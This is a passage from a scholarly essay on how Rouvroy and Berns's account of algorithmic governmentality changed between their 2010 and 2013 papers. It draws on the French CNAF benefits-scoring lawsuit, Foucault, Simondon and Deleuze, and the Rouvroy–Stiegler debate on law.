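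So a collective challenge succeeded on privacy grounds. The coalition did not have to identify the people flagged or show that they had anything in common. One of the main reasons the court struck down the legislation was the same opacity that Rouvroy and Berns had expected to block any challenge.

The French case concerns the national family benefits agency, CNAF, which uses an algorithm to choose whom to check. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, filed *Application instituting proceedings* (2024) with fourteen other organisations. The application describes a system that gives claimants a risk score between 0 and 1 and affects 32.3 million people. The coalition asked the Conseil d'État to annul a decision by the agency's director, relying on data protection law and the ban on discrimination.

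The profile matched some familiar categories. In a later filing, La Quadrature du Net argued that targeting single-parent families is direct discrimination by sex, since women head most of them. The group's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that the French ombudsman confirmed serious discrimination in an opinion to the court in October 2025. According to a coalition statement published by Solidaires, a trade union body that joined the case, an internal CNAF study from 2025 also found discriminatory effects. EU law also forbids indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. People can therefore challenge the effects of a category even if it is not socially familiar, but they need figures that show whom it disadvantages.

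Ten more organisations joined in January 2026, bringing the total to 25. La Quadrature du Net then expected a public hearing in the spring and wanted the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the Court of Justice, so that a ruling would apply across Europe. The case was still undecided in February 2026, when the coalition filed further observations. According to a note of a meeting of the agency's ethics group, published by CNAF (2025), the risk of litigation over targeting models was high and a debate about random checks would be hard to avoid.

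Rouvroy and Berns can fairly reply that the coalitions challenged systems they already knew about. SyRI had a name and a statute. CNAF's algorithm had little publicity and, for years, little opposition. Deputies who proposed an amendment in the Assemblée nationale date its use to 2010, the year of the *Multitudes* article. In a written question to the government, *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*, Couturier dates La Quadrature du Net's report on the system to 27 November 2023. The lawsuit followed in October 2024, so the algorithm ran for some fourteen years before a coalition took it to court. Many other systems have no critics because nobody outside the institution knows they exist. The Uber drivers noticed when they lost access to the platform, but a taxpayer whose refund arrives late may suspect nothing.

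Even a known system can change while a court is considering it. CNAF replaced its 2018 model with a new one in January 2026. It published the new version on 15 January but, according to La Quadrature du Net, still defended the secrecy of its source code before the court five days later. The coalition then had to request the old model, which the agency had been using when it made the disputed decision. La Quadrature du Net (2026) had received no reply when it filed in February. This resembles the series of dodges that Rouvroy and Berns described in 2009. A collective challenge is clearly conceivable, but somebody must first expose the system and then keep track of its changes.

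To prevent late discovery, Rouvroy and Berns propose examining these technologies while EU officials and researchers are still planning them. They note that industrialists lead the EU-funded research consortia, so they are well placed to secure favourable regulation for their own devices. The European Commission had begun to encourage consortia to include researchers from the humanities and social sciences. Rouvroy and Berns wonder whether these researchers, once inside a consortium, will question the way of governing that a device serves as well as its design. Rouvroy's own centre was in this position on the MIAUCE project. But scrutiny of EU research would miss any model that a benefits agency or tax office builds with its own files and staff.

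## What did the 2013 paper on algorithmic governmentality keep and change?

*Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation* appeared in 2013 in *Réseaux*, a French journal of communication research. It is about twice as long as the 2010 article. Rouvroy and Berns kept most of the earlier article's argument, but they cite that article only once in the text, for the passage on the statistical body.

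| Shared idea | 2010 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Collection, data mining, profiling | pp. 90–92 | pp. 168–173 |
| Harmlessness | pp. 96–99 | pp. 170, 183 |
| Governing from reality | p. 96 | p. 184 |
| "Memory of the future" | pp. 93, 96 | p. 182 |
| Statistical body | p. 96 | p. 191 |

Unlike the 2010 article, the 2013 paper explicitly defines algorithmic governmentality (p. 173). It is a kind of rationality, "(a)normative or (a)political", that relies on automatically collecting, aggregating and analysing huge quantities of data to model, anticipate and affect possible behaviour in advance. The bracketed letters are a hedge, because this form of government produces norms but does not seem to measure anyone against a general standard.

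In 2013 Rouvroy and Berns also stop treating "statistical government" as a near-synonym for algorithmic government, and instead describe a passage from the first to the second. Older statistics compared people with the "average man", a figure that the nineteenth-century Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet treated as an ideal. A taxpayer could always reply that she was not average. Now each person seems to get a profile of her own that changes as she does, which leaves her nothing to define herself against. But the 12% fraud rate in the tax example is still an average, taken over 5,000 files, and the nurse who files after midnight could reply that she is not average if anyone told her about it.

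### Less of a break with Foucault

In 2010, Rouvroy and Berns used the word "incommensurable" to set algorithmic governmentality apart from Foucault's arts of governing (p. 89). They had dropped this claim by 2013, when they wrote that algorithmic governmentality corresponds fairly well to what he called a security apparatus (p. 175). In Foucault's scheme, law forbids, discipline prescribes, and security lets people and goods circulate while adjusting their surroundings to cancel unwanted outcomes or keep them within limits. The tax office's online form would fit this description of security.

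Rouvroy and Berns add in a footnote that algorithmic government opens "new ruptures" within the security model. But they also say it deepens a liberal ideal in which the project of governing appears to vanish (pp. 183–184). This comes close to retracting the 2010 claim, though they do not present it that way.

Other readers of Foucault have given reasons to welcome the change. The philosopher Patrick Gamez accepts that digital capitalism alters both what counts as knowledge and how people become subjects, but argues that it is continuous with biopolitics, Foucault's term for power over the life of populations. If he is right, "incommensurable" was too strong. Rouvroy and Berns's best reply is the point in their footnote that a familiar form of power can contain real breaks. Scholars have not settled where those breaks lie. Domiciano, in *Governamentalidade e governamentalidade algorítmica*,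 compares their concept with Foucault's, looking for continuities and differences. Rouvroy (2016), in *La gouvernementalité algorithmique*, offered only provisional thoughts on what is completely new in algorithmic governmentality compared with capitalism and neoliberalism.

The last part of the 2010 article calls for a "genealogical" critique (p. 103), meaning Foucault's practice of tracing how a form of knowledge and a form of power grew up together. By 2013 Rouvroy and Berns thought that algorithmic governmentality takes us out of the genealogical perspective, because it keeps "shuffling the cards", breaking events into data and recombining them (p. 174). Warnsholdt (2021), in *Wie ist Geschichte a priori möglich?*, asks more broadly what critique can still do in the face of algorithmic prediction, and refers to Rouvroy among others. The 2013 paper's pessimism about genealogy seems overdone.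 Profilers may not care about the history of data, but the institutions that mine the data have a history, and Berns's own book on the census had already shown that such a history can be written.

### A double that people never meet

Rouvroy and Berns wrote in 2010 that "new subjects are produced" (p. 97). In 2013 they say that algorithmic governmentality produces no *subjectivation* (p. 173), by which they mean the process of becoming someone who can reflect on herself and answer for what she does. The reversal is partly verbal, because the "subjects" of 2010 were fragments of data, never whole people. The argument also changed in substance, because the 2010 article holds that this form of government still presupposes people's capacity to reflect (pp. 96–97), while the 2013 paper holds that it bypasses that capacity.

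It deals instead with the statistical double, the set of correlations that an institution governs in a person's place. Rouvroy and Berns compare this with older forms of power (p. 181). A penitent in the confessional has to examine her soul, and a legal subject learns to care about equality and fair procedure. These practices form them as subjects, who may then resist. A person has no such relation to her double. Rouvroy and Berns consider this the fundamental problem, more than any theft of data or invasion of privacy, because the double is too detached from her for her to recognise or fight it.

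The 2013 paper's main example is an airline ticket (pp. 176–177). A traveller looks up a flight from Brussels to Pisa, leaving in three days, and sees a price of 180 euros. She checks other sites, finds nothing cheaper and comes back half an hour later to a price of 230 euros. According to Rouvroy and Berns, the site has given her the profile of a "captive traveller", and the sudden rise is meant to make her buy by reflex. If she uses another computer with a different IP address, the price is 180 euros again.

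Rouvroy and Berns do not name the airline or offer any evidence of how it set its prices, so the story is only an illustration. It also partly undermines their claim that people have "no relation" to their statistical doubles, because the traveller who changes computers has discovered her double and the assumptions it contains about her. Most people would lack the curiosity to do this and would simply pay, but the phrase still describes a common situation better than a necessary one. They leave room for this when they recommend knowledge, including technical knowledge, of the gap between people and their statistical representations (pp. 181–182).

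Rouvroy and Berns also anticipate two objections to the idea that individuals are disappearing, and they accept both (pp. 179–180). The first is that many people spend their days cultivating an online self, and they agree that social networks produce "hyper-subjects". The second is that a smart environment that spares us trivial choices might free our minds for better things. They think it too hasty to speak of the individual's dissolution, and claim only that occasions for becoming a subject are growing scarcer. This claim is more careful than the 2010 article's but harder to test, since they do not say how to count such occasions.

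The other objection is that machines do not govern anybody, because people design and order them. Bunz (2022), in *how not to be governed like this by our digital technologies*, asks whether we are governed *with* digital technology, as an instrument of power, or *by* it. The 2010 article leaves this unclear. It first calls data mining and profiling instruments (p. 88), but later says that people lend themselves to their own government without any outside authority (p. 97). In 2013 Rouvroy and Berns reply that they never meant that devices arise independently of human intentions (p. 166). Even self-learning systems carry their designers' expectations and view of the world. But Rouvroy and Berns want to study a different matter, a norm that refers to no prior standard. That choice is reasonable, but anyone who wanted to change the norm would have to start with the human intentions they set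 aside.

### Networks that do not liberate

In 2010, Rouvroy and Berns argued that this government targets dividual fragments rather than people (p. 94). In 2013, they argued that it targets relations (p. 184). The data are relations, the knowledge drawn from them consists of relations between relations, and the resulting action changes relations. In the tax example, a record links a return to the hour of filing. The profile links late filing to new phone numbers, rounded amounts and fraud. The online form then alters the link between taxpayers who match the profile and a deduction. The software can do all this without information about what lies behind the things it connects. In *Algorithmic Governmentality and the End(s) of Critique* (2014), Rouvroy attributed both the loss of any outside standard and the avoidance of individuals to this focus on relations.

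The 2013 paper's new target brings in new philosophers, including Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher of technology. Simondon objected to starting with finished individuals and adding their relations afterwards. He thought that individuals take shape through relations, and that this requires a mismatch, which he called *disparation*. In the simplest case, eyesight, the left and right eyes receive slightly different images, and the viewer sees depth because the images do not coincide.

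Deleuze, whose "dividual" was already central to the 2010 paper, also wrote *Mille plateaux* (1980) with the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. The book contrasts the tree, which has a trunk and branches, with the rhizome, a root network that has no centre or top and can grow a connection anywhere. They wanted the rhizome to help people resist hierarchies.

Profiling closely resembles a rhizome. It has no fixed categories and no "normal man" as its standard, and its connections keep changing. Rouvroy and Berns had called the dividual "rhizomatic" in passing in 2010 (p. 94). In 2013 they consider the awkward possibility that data mining has built what the philosophers of liberation asked for, and they argue that the likeness is only superficial (pp. 187–192). A person has many profiles, but all of them refer back to her, so she is multiple without encountering anyone else. Personalised offers reach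 her before she has formed a wish. The system is also meant to exclude whatever was not predicted, although a relation can change people only if something unforeseen can come out of it. Rouvroy and Berns concede that the old hierarchies disappear, but they argue that this "liberation" falls short of freedom in the strong sense (p. 192).

For example, the database relates the 5,000 taxpayers closely to each other, though none of them has met another or has any reason to. Rouvroy later gave the example of an online bookshop that recommends what similar customers bought, which suggests a community whose members have no chance of meeting.

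This should worry readers who hoped that networks would be liberating because they lack a centre, but for others it mostly restates the 2010 worry about the unforeseen in more difficult language. Rouvroy and Berns also claim more than they show when they say that this form of government removes all disparity, since their own airline example depends on a mismatch between two prices.

### From meta-rights to "le commun"

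The 2013 paper leaves out the three meta-rights. Rouvroy and Berns now want to save *le commun*, "the common" (p. 193), which they describe as an in-between place where people appear before one another, speak to one another and give accounts of themselves in all their differences. They call this appearance *com-parution*, a play on the French word for appearing in court. The common depends on people differing from one another, because people who were already alike would have no need to talk.

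The common partly continues the "outside" of 2010, which was also a space distinct from recorded reality. But the common exists only between people, while the meta-rights protected capacities that each person has. The common would also be much harder for a lawyer to use. A claimant can tell a judge that she had no chance to explain herself, but she could hardly base a claim on a lack of *disparation*. Rouvroy and Berns admit that they have not resolved the questions they raise.

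The 2013 paper strengthens Rouvroy and Berns's legal criticism but, oddly, drops their legal proposal. In a footnote (p. 171), they criticise Article 15 of the 1995 Directive, which the 2010 article did not discuss, for covering only personal data. They also do not repeat the 2010 claim that collective challenge is "unthinkable". Petersmann and Van Den Meerssche, who studied digital border controls, write in *On phantom publics, clusters, and collectives* (2024) that governance by data is "reconfiguring" collective life. This claim is milder than the 2010 one and more consistent with the lawsuits over SyRI and the French benefits algorithm.

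### Rouvroy and Stiegler on law

Rouvroy returned to the subject of law in October 2014, in a debate with the philosopher of technology Bernard Stiegler at the Centre Pompidou in Paris. *Le régime de vérité numérique* (Rouvroy and Stiegler, 2015) is the published discussion. Rouvroy said that rights over personal data are necessary but do not cover a system that classifies crowds without regard to any particular individual (p. 122). She added that the law does not yet protect people's interest in not being judged in advance for everything they might do or suffer (p. 121).

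In her hypothetical case, a life insurer searches online forums for victims of domestic violence and refuses to cover them because they may die early. The insurer treats a possible death as though it had nearly happened. This comes closer to a usable right than anything in the 2013 paper, and a legislature could write it as a ban on using certain predictions. She was less hopeful about leaving the final decision to a human. A judge who releases a prisoner against the software's advice takes personal responsibility for any new offence, and so is tempted to follow the advice (p. 120).

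Stiegler admired the analysis but made objections that also apply to the 2010 article. Rouvroy and Berns had written there that much of life cannot be translated into digital data (pp. 88–89). Stiegler answered that everything can be digitised, and that what matters is whether calculation is enough to deal with it (p. 130). Rouvroy replied that birth, illness and suffering still befall people unpredictably and move others to empathy (pp. 137–138). She conceded that this holds only "for the moment", which makes it a fragile defence. Rouvroy and Berns had a better one in the 2010 article, where they wrote that a statistical body cannot undergo an event, however much of a life it records.

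Stiegler also thought that algorithmic governmentality was bound to fail (p. 127). He cited the admission by Alan Greenspan, former head of the US central bank, during the 2008 financial crisis that the models had covered only about twenty years of data (p. 131). This is a strong counterexample to the idea that a failed prediction merely becomes input for the next one. Rouvroy agreed that such reasoning does not hold up, but observed that people use it anyway (p. 138). She could have added that banks kept using models after the crash. Stiegler did not want to ban the technology. He wanted tools that leave room for interpretation, and people able to interrupt the automatic process when they need to decide.

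Stiegler and Rouvroy agreed that law cannot be reduced to fact. For Stiegler, law is a promise about how the world should be, which people make knowing that they will partly break it (p. 128). Rouvroy gave a more technical reason: a confession in court counts as true because the law gives it that value, whatever actually happened (p. 139). She worried that lawyers who defer to economists' facts are giving up this independence, and urged them to practise law "seriously", in all its dryness. Her position is closer to the 2010 article, in which she and Berns wanted to revive existing rights, than to the philosophy of the 2013 paper. She also tied law to the common, saying that disagreement makes spaces for deliberation necessary (p. 138).

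At the end, Rouvroy said that data mining and profiling are symptoms, and that the causes lie in a certain "laziness" that leads us to let algorithms decide for us (p. 139). In 2010, she and Berns had expressly denied that laziness explained why people leave traces (p. 97). The two statements are compatible, since leaving traces is different from delegating decisions, but in the later one Rouvroy blames the governed, which she and Berns had avoided doing in the article.

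The English translation in *The Digital Regime of Truth* (Rouvroy and Stiegler, 2016) reverses the point of Rouvroy's argument about reflexes. In French, she says that nothing is less voluntary than having one's attention caught. In the translation, she says that nothing is "more voluntary" than catching someone's attention.

### Which paper do people cite now?

Recent writing cites the 2013 paper. In December 2025 the international association of French-speaking sociologists (AISLF) issued *Données, corps et sociétés*, a call for papers for a meeting in Bergamo the following summer, with "gouvernementalité algorithmique" in its subtitle. The call cites the 2013 paper twice but not the 2010 article. The first citation supports the claim that surveillance has spread into everyday life and the gestures people make in front of screens, and the second concerns AI systems that automate the collection,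 sorting and interpretation of data. AISLF also asks whether social control now works through "voluntary servitude", a phrase Rouvroy and Berns had used in 2010 (p. 97), but does not connect the question to their article.

Rouvroy and Berns's 2013 paper has been translated from French into English, as *Algorithmic Governmentality and Prospects of Emancipation*, and into Spanish, as *Gobernabilidad algorítmica y perspectivas de emancipación*. In April 2026 the website Foucault News posted extracts from the English version's opening, on big data and the average man, and from its comparison with security apparatuses.

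Two items are too few to show how the 2013 paper is generally cited, but the sociologists cite it for automated collection and sorting, which the 2010 article had already described, and don't use Simondon or the common. They also call the resulting forms of governmentality "unprecedented", which is closer to Rouvroy and Berns's position in 2010 than to their position in 2013.
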